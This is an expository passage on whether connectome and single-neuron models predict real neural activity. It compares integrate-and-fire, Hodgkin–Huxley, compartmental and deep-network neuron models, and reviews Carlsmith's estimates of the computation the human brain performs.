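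Signals can also travel between neurons by indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues couldn't just compare their results with a list of synapses. They built a model of the whole network, with connection strengths taken from the connectome and signs estimated from gene activity, and stimulated each model neuron in turn. They scored its predictions with R², a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average response. The model scored below 0. When they fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, but allowed no connections beyond those in the map, the agreement improved but was still poor.

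Part of the reason is signalling outside synapses. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing connections, but three types of neuron responded strongly to it when the model predicted little or no response. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein neurons need to release peptides and some other modulators. In these mutants, the three responses shrank or vanished. The team found 53 further pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside synapses, some of them in less than a second. The mutants' activity also matched the wiring somewhat better than normal worms' did, as expected if the missing signals travel outside the wiring.

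However, the added genes and the drug that switched them on slowed the worms' crawling from 0.15 to 0.02 millimetres per second, so signals may also have travelled differently than in normal worms. Stimulating one neuron at a time also can't reveal effects that need two active neurons. Peptides may matter less in larger brains because they have further to drift.

### How much of the detail matters

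*Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* reaches a much more favourable conclusion about the map. It describes a simple linear model that allows influence between neurons only where the connectome has a synapse, with strengths fitted to recordings from stimulated worms. Measured responses vary from worm to worm, which limits how well any model can do. In worms it had not been fitted to, the model predicted responses 92% as well as the responses reproduced from worm to worm. Shuffling the connections made the predictions much worse, and adding connections beyond the map didn't help.

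The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the 92% allows for variation between worms and R² does not. Still, both results fit the view that the map shows where signals can travel but that their strength has to be measured. The disagreement is over peptides. Adding connections for them might not improve a model because peptides hardly matter, or because the fitted synapses already account for their effects. In the second case, the model would reproduce RID's influence through synapses that don't carry it in the worm, so it would be simulating that influence, not emulating it. Experiments on the mutants that can't release peptides could distinguish the two explanations. If the second is right, a model fitted to normal worms, with its synapses left unchanged, would wrongly predict that RID's influence survives in these mutants.

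Some evidence suggests that even the exact wiring matters less than its broad statistics. Up to half of the synaptic connections differ between worms of the same age and sex, yet the worms behave much alike. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites experiments in which general features of the network, such as its highly connected hub neurons, explained much about which neurons are active together. In *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, Nichele (2026) used worm connectomes as fixed networks and trained only a small output stage for a set of tasks. Randomised networks of the same size often did better than the real ones.

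That is a good reason to doubt that the worm's wiring is specially suited to computing in general. It is much weaker evidence about emulation, because many different networks can feed a trained output stage, and a network can do well on the chosen tasks without behaving like a worm. In the linear model, which was meant to predict real worms, shuffling the wiring made the predictions much worse.

To decide between these views, researchers could fit a series of models to the same recordings. The simplest would be a rewired control, which keeps chosen statistics of the connectome but scrambles which neurons connect to each other. The next would use the real wiring, and later ones would add gap junctions, different ion channels for each type of neuron, and peptides. Models with more parameters fit more easily, so researchers would have to compare them on experiments not used in the fitting, such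 as stimulating two neurons together, silencing a neuron, or testing the mutants. If the rewired control predicts those results as well as a repeat of the experiment does, the exact wiring is unnecessary for that purpose. If only the models with peptides predict them, the model has to include peptides. The answer might differ between a worm's crawling and its learning, so a result for one behaviour can't be assumed to hold for the whole animal.

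Researchers can't yet run the same test by rewiring a living brain, because that would require altering individual synapses at scale, which *Connectomes* describes as still an aspiration. Gathering enough data from stimulated worms would also be slow. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal to work out how every neuron in the worm turns inputs into outputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments.

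OpenWorm has begun to plan tests like these. Its *DD010* (2026) requires checks on single cells, network activity, movement and responses to interventions, including a comparison with the UNC-31 mutants. For network activity, the OpenWorm roadmap sets the pass mark at a correlation of 0.5 with the signal-propagation atlas. A model could pass while accounting for only a quarter of the variation in the measurements, so a pass would indicate progress but would not mean the model was complete.

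## Testing a model of a single neuron

The builders of BAAIWorm checked only five of its neurons against electrical recordings, although a single neuron is much easier to test than a whole worm. A researcher can inject a known current into one cell and record how its voltage responds. But a current injected into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, so a model can pass this test even if its dendrites are wrong.

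### The models and what they cost

The leaky integrate-and-fire model is the simplest in wide use. It is a point neuron, which means that it has no spatial extent. It treats the cell as a capacitor that stores charge and steadily leaks it:

C dV/dt = I − (V − E)/R

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, E is the resting voltage and I is the incoming current. C is the membrane's capacitance, or how much charge it takes to change the voltage, and R is its resistance, which is high if the leak is slow. When V reaches a fixed threshold, the model registers a spike and V drops back to E.

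Suppose a cell has a resistance of 200 megaohms and a capacitance of 100 picofarads, rests at −70 millivolts and spikes at −50. Multiplying R by C gives a time constant of 20 milliseconds, which sets how fast the voltage responds. Now inject a steady 150 picoamps. Without a threshold, the voltage would settle R × I = 30 millivolts above rest, at −40, following the curve

V = −70 + 30 × (1 − e^(−t/20))

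with t in milliseconds. It rises by about 1.5 millivolts in the first millisecond, then more slowly as the leak grows. It reaches −50 when the part in brackets equals 20/30, which happens at t = 20 × ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds. If the current continues, the cell spikes every 22 milliseconds, or about 45 times a second. At 100 picoamps or less it never spikes, because the leak cancels the current before the voltage gets to the threshold.

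Many real neurons slow down when a steady current continues, and the basic model can't do that. Generalized versions add variables that carry the after-effects of each spike. Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*, compared five versions, starting with the basic model. In the fullest one,

C dV/dt = I + I₁ + I₂ − (V − E)/R

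where I₁ and I₂ are currents that each spike switches on and that fade at different rates. The threshold also moves. One part of it jumps after every spike and then decays, and another part slowly follows the voltage. In the example above, if the first spike left the threshold 5 millivolts higher and the increase had not yet faded, the second spike would come 36 milliseconds after the first instead of 22.

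Integrate-and-fire models leave out the shape of the spike itself. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 after experiments on squid axons, produces the spike from ion channels:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

The last three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the conductance with every channel open, and each E is the voltage at which that current changes direction. The gates m, h and n run from 0 (shut) to 1 (open), and each follows an equation of the form dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m, where α and β are voltage-dependent opening and closing rates. The model needs no preset threshold because a rise in voltage opens sodium channels, which raises the voltage further until the slower potassium channels bring it down again.

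A compartmental model divides the cell into connected pieces and gives each piece its own voltage and channels. For piece i,

C_i dV_i/dt = I_i − (current through the channels of piece i) + Σ g_ij (V_j − V_i)

where the last term adds up the current from each neighbouring piece j. This lets the model represent where on the dendrites a signal arrives.

The operation counts below are rough estimates based on these equations. They assume about 40 operations per time step for each gate, mostly to calculate α and β, and very short time steps where the model must reproduce the shape of a spike. The compartmental example is a rat neuron with 639 dendritic segments and 12 ion channels per segment, counting one gate per channel.

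| Model | Time step | Operations per step | Operations per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 ms | 5 | 5,000 |
| Fullest generalized version | 1 ms | 15 | 15,000 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 0.025 ms | 120 | 5 million |
| Compartmental, 639 segments | 0.025 ms | 300,000 | 12 billion |

The table leaves out synaptic input, which can require more computation than the neuron itself in the simplest models. A cell that receives 16,000 spikes a second needs at least 16,000 additions a second to process them. Even so, the compartmental model requires about two million times as much computation as the basic one for the neuron alone, so it matters a lot whether the extra detail improves predictions.

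### Scoring a prediction

Almost any model can match a cell's response to a steady current if its firing rate is tuned. Researchers therefore inject an irregular current, fit the model to part of the recording and use the fitted model to predict the rest. Teeter and colleagues used two noisy currents with the same statistics, one for fitting and one for testing. Each current ran for three seconds at each of three strengths, centred on 75%, 100% and 125% of the current needed to trigger a spike.

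In the late 2000s, the Quantitative Single-Neuron Modeling Competition and its successors turned this procedure into a public contest. Entrants received the current injected into a cell and part of its response, and had to predict the spikes in the part the organisers withheld. A common score counts the predicted spikes that fall within a few milliseconds of a real one, then subtracts the number expected by chance. Without the subtraction, a model could improve its score by firing more. If a match means that a predicted spike falls within 4 milliseconds of a real one, a model that fires at random 10 times a second will match about 8% of the cell's spikes by chance, and one that fires 50 times a second will match about a third.

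A real neuron given the same current twice does not spike at exactly the same times, so no model can match every recording perfectly. Teeter and colleagues allowed for this by repeating the test current. At a resolution of 10 milliseconds, they measured how much of the variation in the cell's spiking the model accounted for, and divided that by how much of the variation in one run of the cell was accounted for by another run. If two runs account for 80% of each other's variation and the model accounts for 56%, the model scores 70%. A score of 100% would mean that the model predicts the cell's spiking as well as a repeat run of the same cell does. The score is not the percentage of spikes predicted correctly, although Teeter and colleagues describe it that way at one point.

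Researchers can also score how well a model predicts the voltage between spikes. A model that predicts voltage well may still predict spikes badly, because a small voltage error near the threshold can add or remove a spike.

### Scores on real mouse neurons

Teeter and colleagues fitted their models to 645 neurons in slices of mouse visual cortex. The table gives the median score for each version on the test current.

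| Model | Cells | All | Inhibitory | Excitatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 645 | 70.2% | 74.7% | 68.0% |
| With a realistic reset and a threshold that rises after spikes | 254 | 67.7% | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| With after-spike currents | 645 | 72.4% | 80.7% | 67.5% |
| With both additions | 254 | 75.9% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| With both, and a threshold that follows voltage | 253 | 77.6% | 84.1% | 74.8% |

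The basic model does surprisingly well, and adding four variables improves its score by only about seven points. That gain is approximate because only some of the cells received the stimulus needed to fit the more complex versions. Inhibitory neurons may be easier to predict partly because they fire more, which provides more data for fitting. They fired a median of 84 spikes in the fitting recordings, compared with 38 for excitatory neurons.

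Oddly, the more realistic reset in the second row made the spike predictions worse than the basic model's but the voltage predictions better. This is probably because Teeter and colleagues set most parameters from the voltage, one mechanism at a time, and tuned only the baseline threshold to the spike times. The realistic reset helped when they also added the after-spike currents.

Compartmental models of neurons from the same Allen Institute database did no better. According to Teeter and colleagues, their median score was 65.1% for 195 cells when the dendrites had no active channels, and 69.3% for 107 cells when they did. The comparison was unfair to the compartmental models because their builders had fitted them to features of the recordings other than spike times. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types*, the paper that describes them,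 reports that models with smaller fitting errors tended to predict spikes better, though some with small errors did poorly and some with large errors did well. The test also made little use of the dendrites, which are the main reason to build a compartmental model, because the electrode was in the cell body.

Another problem with compartmental models is that fitting one twice to the same data can give two very different sets of parameters, as Teeter and colleagues point out. If both sets predict the spikes, we can't tell from the predictions which channels the cell has, so a better score would not solve this problem.

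### What dendrites can compute

In an integrate-and-fire model, a synapse's position matters only through the strength the modeller gives it. In a real neuron, a signal's effect depends on nearby activity on the same dendrite. Much of this dependence comes from NMDA receptors, which respond to the transmitter glutamate but pass much current only if the local voltage is already raised. Several neighbouring synapses active together can therefore have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The current lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the inputs don't have to arrive at the same instant. If enough arrive, the branch can produce its own local spike. Some large cortical neurons can also produce a long-lasting calcium spike in the dendrite that extends towards the surface of the brain.

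In simulations of a mouse neuron with nine synapses on one branch, the voltage at the cell body also depends on whether the synapses fire in order towards the cell body or away from it. A point neuron with nine equal synapses would respond the same way to both orders.

Dendrites may compute functions that a single point neuron can't. The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), in which the neuron should respond to either of two inputs but not to both. A point neuron that adds its inputs can't do this, because if either input alone makes it fire, both together will too. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes experiments on calcium-based dendritic spikes that are largest when the input just reaches threshold and smaller when it is stronger. A dendritic branch with such spikes can respond to either input alone but barely respond to both together.

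The same review traces the idea of the neuron as a small network to Poirazi and Mel, who found in 2003 that a two-layer network could predict the response of a simulated pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex. The first-layer units represented dendritic branches, and the output unit represented the cell body. Early studies of this kind predicted average firing rates. Predicting each spike to the millisecond is a harder test, and it led to a much larger network.

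### A deep network that copies a simulated neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to reproduce a neuron's output from its synaptic inputs. They simulated the neuron using Hay and colleagues' 2011 compartmental model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from rat cortex. Doing the same with a living cell would require knowing when every spike reached each of its thousands of synapses.

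They drove the simulated cell with random input equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones firing four times a second. The cell spiked about once a second. To check the method, they first copied an integrate-and-fire neuron, which took a network with only one hidden unit. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to copy the layer 5 cell, but a temporal convolutional network, which applies learned filters to a window of recent input, worked. It had seven layers of 128 units each.

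Beniaguev and colleagues scored the network's spike predictions by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the network gives a higher chance of spiking to a random millisecond in which the cell spiked than to one in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.9911 and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage.

A model with an AUC of 0.99 can still predict many false spikes when the cell is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. To turn the network's probabilities into spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a cut-off that gave a false alarm in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, or about two false alarms for every real spike. Some of these will be real spikes predicted a millisecond or two early or late, which the measure counts as errors, so the team also compared the timing of the predicted and real spikes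 directly.

They then removed the NMDA receptors, leaving only the faster AMPA receptors to carry excitation, and increased the input to keep the cell firing at about the same rate. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units now scored 0.9913. It gave almost no weight to synapses on the most distant dendrites, which suggests that without NMDA receptors those synapses barely affect the output. A single hidden unit was not enough, so other features of the cell also add some complexity.

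Beniaguev and colleagues estimated that a layer 5 neuron is equivalent to a seven-layer network, but they called their network's size an upper bound because their training might have missed a smaller one. The version published in *Neuron*, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the network already performed close to its best with four layers. *In the Spotlight*, from Beniaguev's institute, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 artificial point neurons, about the number in five to seven layers of 128 units. That is the number of units in one successful network, and a different design gives a very different number.

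### A much smaller equivalent

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, reproduced the behavior of the same simulated cell with a model about a thousand times smaller. Their model has a set of memory units that each decay at their own rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates these units based on their current values and the new inputs. A convolutional network has no such memory, so it must recompute the cell's state from a long window of past input.

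The seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable parameters. The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron reached an AUC of 0.991 with about 53,000. A version that first adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite reached the same score with 8,104 parameters, and an even smaller version did so with 5,329. Most of the original network's size therefore came from its architecture, not from the complexity of the neuron.

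The cell is still a good deal more complicated than an integrate-and-fire neuron. Spieler and colleagues needed between 10 and 20 memory units for accurate predictions, whereas the most complex model in the Allen study has five variables. Accuracy also fell significantly when they removed the hidden layer, so the cell does more than add up its inputs. The branch version's success fits Poirazi and Mel's account fairly well. Inputs on one stretch of dendrite can be summed first, as long as the model then combines the sums nonlinearly. But the modeller has to know which synapses are neighbours, and the predictions got worse when Spieler and colleagues ignored that information.

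If a program uses every parameter once per simulated millisecond, the seven-layer network needs about 18 billion operations per simulated second, and the smallest branch version about 11 million. This gap matters for estimates that multiply the operations per neuron by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain. The seven-layer network's count is at least as high as the rough count for the compartmental model, but Beniaguev and colleagues found that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster, probably because graphics processors run such networks very efficiently.

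Spieler and colleagues caution that their model does not explain how the cell works. Its memory units don't correspond to particular ion channels, so it simulates the cell without modeling its individual channels.

All of these networks copy a compartmental model, so even a perfect copy would include the model's mistakes. Those mistakes can be large. The Allen Institute's compartmental models scored 65% to 69% on real spikes, although they are models of other cells and were fitted differently.

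### Are human neurons more complex?

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, turned the difficulty of copying a neuron into a measure of its complexity. They trained the same three-layer network on 12 simulated human neurons and 12 simulated rat neurons, and converted each AUC into an index:

index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

The index is 0 when the AUC is 0.999 and 1 when the AUC is 0.9, so neurons that are harder to copy score higher. The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22. In the released data, *FCI neuron TCNs*, every human neuron scored higher than every rat neuron. Another paper, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, compares one human and one rat cell from layers 2 and 3 and finds the human cell harder to copy at every network depth.

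The averages convert back to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. The error was twice as large for human neurons, but the network copied both kinds well. Every network in the release had only three layers and scored above 0.99. The file names also label the dendrites as passive, which suggests that the models leave out calcium spikes and other active responses that might make real neurons harder to copy.

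To find the source of the difference, Aizenbud and colleagues gave the human cells rat synapses. The gap shrank but did not disappear, so both the synapses and the shape of the cell seem to contribute. The human synapses had stronger NMDA currents that depended more steeply on voltage, though at least one earlier study disputes this species difference. Of 58 measurements of shape, the total area of the dendrites predicted the index best, accounting for 74% of its variation. The paper's further result that 23 measurements together explain the index completely is uninformative, because with only 24 cells, a formula with 23 measurements and a constant can fit almost any set of scores exactly.

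The final paper appeared in *PNAS* in July 2026. The press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, announced that human neurons perform more complex computations than those of other mammals. The study compared human neurons only with rat neurons, and only in simulation. Its score measures how hard a neuron is to copy, so a cell that combined its inputs in a complicated but useless way would also score high.

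*What can a neuron compute* (2026) addresses usefulness more directly by training the synapses of a simulated rat layer 5 neuron. Its method uses a deep network that mimics the cell to calculate how each synapse should change. The trained cell classified images and sounds much better than an integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solved XOR and 10-bit parity, the task of telling whether the number of active inputs out of ten is odd or even. Removing the dendrites' nonlinear responses, or collapsing the dendrites altogether, made the cell perform markedly worse.

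This shows what such a cell could do with well-chosen synapses. A real neuron would need a way to find those synapses, and the training method relies on backpropagation, which calculates how each synapse contributed to the error. Neuroscientists don't know how a single neuron could do that calculation. Experiments on tissue from surgical patients have found NMDA-type responses when several synapses on a human dendrite far from the cell body are active together. Living human cells therefore have at least one of the features the model uses, but the experiments don't show that a neuron uses it to recognise images.

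Complex neurons might also be unnecessary if a larger number of simple ones could do the same job. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) makes this testable by building networks from Expressive Leaky Memory neurons and varying the number of memory units in each neuron separately from the number of neurons.

### Accurate for which inputs, cells and purposes

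A neuron model's accuracy can be judged only relative to the inputs used to test it. Large swings in the injected current make spikes easier to predict, because they force the cell to fire at particular moments. *Automated High-Throughput Characterization of Single Neurons by Means of Simplified Spiking Models* (Pozzorini, Mensi and colleagues, 2015) also reports good predictions of spikes and voltage from a generalized integrate-and-fire model. But it used a different kind of current, and Teeter and colleagues warn that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Current injected at the cell body differs even more from input through synapses. The Allen study tested real cells but bypassed their dendrites, while the deep-network studies included dendrites but used only simulated cells. A convincing test would activate many known synapses on a living neuron, in patterns not used to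 fit the model, and compare the neuron's spikes with the model's.

Cell type can affect a model's score more than the choice of model does. For one group of inhibitory neurons, which carry the protein parvalbumin, the basic integrate-and-fire model had a median score of 93.1%, and the fullest version reached 96.7%. For one group of excitatory neurons in the deepest layer of the cortex, the scores were 60.4% and 63.6%. A target such as "predict 90% of the explainable variation" has therefore been met for some neurons but is far off for others. There is also little reason to expect results from a large rat pyramidal neuron to hold for a small fly neuron. In *C. elegans*, where most neurons probably don't spike, models have to be scored differently, based on voltage or on the signals a neuron passes to other cells.

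Predicting how a drug that blocks one ion channel will affect a cell requires a model that includes the channel, even if a simpler model predicts spikes better. Someone building a network of millions of neurons may prefer the simpler model if its errors don't change what the network does. Teeter and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how precisely a neuron model has to time its spikes for use in a network. The required precision probably depends on the circuit. A 5-millisecond error would hardly matter where neurons signal by their average firing rate, but it could stop a circuit that compares when sounds reach the two ears from working, since those differences are less than a millisecond.

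## Estimating how much computation a brain performs

Multiplying the operation counts for single-neuron models by the human brain's 86 billion neurons gives about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s with the leaky integrate-and-fire model and about 10^21 FLOP/s with the 639-segment compartmental model. Which estimate is relevant depends on what it will be used for.

### Enough, faithful or minimal

Someone who asks how much computation a brain performs may want to know how much computing would be enough for a machine to do everything a human brain can do, how much it would take to simulate the brain's mechanisms, or the minimum any machine would need to match the brain's abilities. The answers can be very different.

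Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, uses a bridge to explain the difference between a sufficient amount of computation and the minimum. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. The only example you know is an old bridge nearby. If it is made of brick, you can count its bricks and conclude that, say, 100,000 are enough. You won't have learned the minimum, because a better design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, but you again learn only how many are enough.

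Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for a machine to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, including learning new ones. His examples include writing code to solve a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a scientific paper within a week. Only inputs and outputs count, so the machine doesn't have to be conscious or work the way a brain does.

Simulating the brain's mechanisms is one way to find an amount of computation sufficient for the brain's tasks, but it may be a wasteful way to do them. Similarly, predicting a hurricane can take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. The minimum computation the tasks require is even harder to learn from a brain. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources. If he is right, the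 minimum can't be far below what the brain uses, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method. A process inside a cell can affect how well the brain performs only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduced those signals could therefore match the brain's abilities, even if it left out most of the chemistry inside the cells. The commonest signal is a spike arriving at a synapse:

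10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10^13 to 10^15 events per second

10^13 to 10^15 events per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per event = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The firing rate is lower than in many earlier estimates, some of which used 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith bases it mainly on how much energy spikes use. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the energy available to the cortex can sustain an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Direct recordings tend to give higher rates, partly because electrodes pick up active cells more easily than quiet ones. Zanichelli and colleagues report typical averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second in human cortex and hippocampus. An average of 10 spikes per second would raise the top of the range tenfold.

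One FLOP per event is enough to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The upper figure of 100 includes 40 FLOP to model how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, an estimate from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar. The other 60 are a margin for anything else the simple model leaves out.

Modeling the neurons themselves also takes computation, because the model must calculate when each one fires. Carlsmith rounds the number of neurons to 100 billion.

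| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit, updated every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13,000 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1.2 million | 10^17 |
| Seven-layer network that copies a cortical neuron | 20 billion | 10^21 |
| Detailed compartmental model | 10 trillion | 10^24 |

The Izhikevich model uses two equations to reproduce many firing patterns, such as bursts, that the basic integrate-and-fire model can't. Carlsmith treats the Izhikevich model as a reasonable default and the Hodgkin–Huxley model as probably more than is needed, so his budget for neurons is also 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

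He marks the estimate in the last row as very uncertain. It is probably much too high, because he inferred it from running time, which depends on the hardware as well as the model. Counting operations from the equations gives the 10^21 mentioned above.

Dendrites are the main reason to think that the estimate for neurons might be too low. Dario Amodei, then another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, argued that their branching shape limits how much computation they can add. For a point neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding the inputs takes 1,000 FLOP, and a nonlinear response at the end takes perhaps 10 more. If the inputs were divided among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear response, the total would rise only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP. Even with a separate nonlinear response for every input, it would rise about elevenfold.

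The argument works less well when combined with the synapse count above, which counts computation only when a spike arrives. If 1,000 synapses each receive one spike per second, together they receive an average of one spike per millisecond. If a model has to recalculate 100 dendritic branches every millisecond, the branches will require far more computation than the synapses.

### Learning and slower signals

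Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOP per event for learning, which changes the strengths of synapses, among other things. Simple rules, which strengthen a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Training by gradient descent, the standard method for artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. A more elaborate model gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which helps keep new memories from erasing old ones. It might take 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one variable per synapse.

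Some kinds of learning are too slow to add much to the brain's total computation. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of the small spines on dendrites appear or disappear over two weeks. But a slow change can require fast calculations, because a synapse may have to track events continually to determine whether to change. Neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, and Carlsmith calls this one of his largest uncertainties.

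He adds no computation for peptides, gap junctions or glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. He doesn't deny that they matter to behaviour, as peptides plainly do in the worm, but he argues that they would add little arithmetic because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precise than signals at synapses. For example, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of peptide. Gap junctions are the hardest case, because current can flow through them all the time. If a simulation has to update them every millisecond, they add little computation only if they are at least a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. He leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor, which is a weak reason if neuroscientists have overlooked gap junctions because these are hard to see.

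Adding the estimates for synapses, neurons and learning would give 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds this back to 10^13 to 10^17 because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter. He says he started from one FLOP per event and then checked how much a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover, so the similarity of the three ranges is not independent evidence for any of them.

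### Which assumption matters most

The estimate depends most on the choice of neuron model, ranging from 10^13 FLOP/s for the simplest unit to 10^21 for the seven-layer network. Evidence since 2020 has weakened the case for the higher figure. Spieler and colleagues modeled the same simulated cell with a much smaller network, which reduces the total for 86 billion neurons to about 10^18 FLOP/s. That total is still calculated as if every neuron were a large pyramidal cell. Zanichelli and colleagues put 69 billion of the brain's neurons in the cerebellum, where most are small cells with few synapses, and only 16 billion in the cortex. Simulating the cortex alone with the smaller model would take about 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A living neuron could still be more complicated than the simulated one that both models copied.

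The next largest effect on the estimate comes from counting operations per spike instead of per time step. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With steps of one millisecond and one FLOP per update, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the estimate from counting one FLOP per spike. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds would add another factor of ten. Uncertainty about the number of synapses changes the estimate only about tenfold.

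The mechanistic method can also mislead by counting the wrong parts. Carlsmith imagines applying it to a V100, an Nvidia graphics chip, without knowing how the chip works. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip performs only about 10^14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. The method may overestimate the brain's computation in a similar way. In local networks of thousands of neurons, the activity sometimes varies in only about ten independent ways, so a model of those ten variables might be enough to perform the whole group's computation.

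Such examples persuade Carlsmith that his range is more likely to be too high than too low. They aren't decisive, because besides counting parts too small to matter, the method can also overlook important ones. He noticed that some experts tended to assume a simple model is adequate until someone shows otherwise, while others tended to assume the biological detail matters until someone shows that it can be left out. Because there is so little evidence, an expert's estimate depends largely on which assumption they start from.

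### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

One way to estimate the brain's computation without counting its parts is to scale up from a part whose job machines can already do. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), calls this the functional method and applies it to the retina and the visual cortex.

The retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye, does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results to the brain along about a million axons. Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10^9 calculations per second, assuming that the work consists of detecting edges and motion. In 1988 he scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith considers scaling by mass, volume, energy use, and numbers of neurons or synapses. The retina is between a thousandth and a millionth of the brain by these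 measures, so Moravec's retina estimate implies between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, adapt to changes in light, and signal that something expected has not appeared. Estimates based on deep networks that predict the retina's output on natural images are 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, and 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. These networks probably use more computation than necessary, since nobody designed them to minimize it. Carlsmith is also unsure how much more computation they would need to model a million cells instead of the small groups in the experiments.

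For the visual cortex, he uses EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories and needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle estimate assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s. It also assumes that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, which contains 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. The task would then use 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, which implies 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Varying the 100-fold multiplier and the 1% share gives results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

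Carlsmith calls those inputs "very made-up". Nobody knows what share of the visual cortex recognises images, or whether it makes sense to assign one, since the same tissue also takes part in prediction, movement and learning. The estimate also depends on current software. If someone invented a network that did the same job with a tenth of the computation, the estimate for the brain would fall to a tenth, even if nobody had learned anything new about brains.

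### Limits from energy and communication

Physics might supply a ceiling. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

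An ordinary computer erases bits whenever it does arithmetic. If each FLOP erased eight bits, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s. With current designs for multiplication circuits, the limit would be about 10^19 FLOP/s. Anders Sandberg's calculation gives 1.6 × 10^22 erasures per second, but he seems to have used a base-10 logarithm where the formula needs a natural one, which makes the energy per bit too small.

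In theory, a computer could perform arbitrarily complicated calculations while erasing very few bits, and simulating that computer on ordinary hardware could take more FLOP/s than the limit allows. Most of the experts who discussed this with Carlsmith nevertheless expected the brain to be far below the limit. Biological parts seem to waste too much energy to approach it. He cites an estimate that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy for the information they handle.

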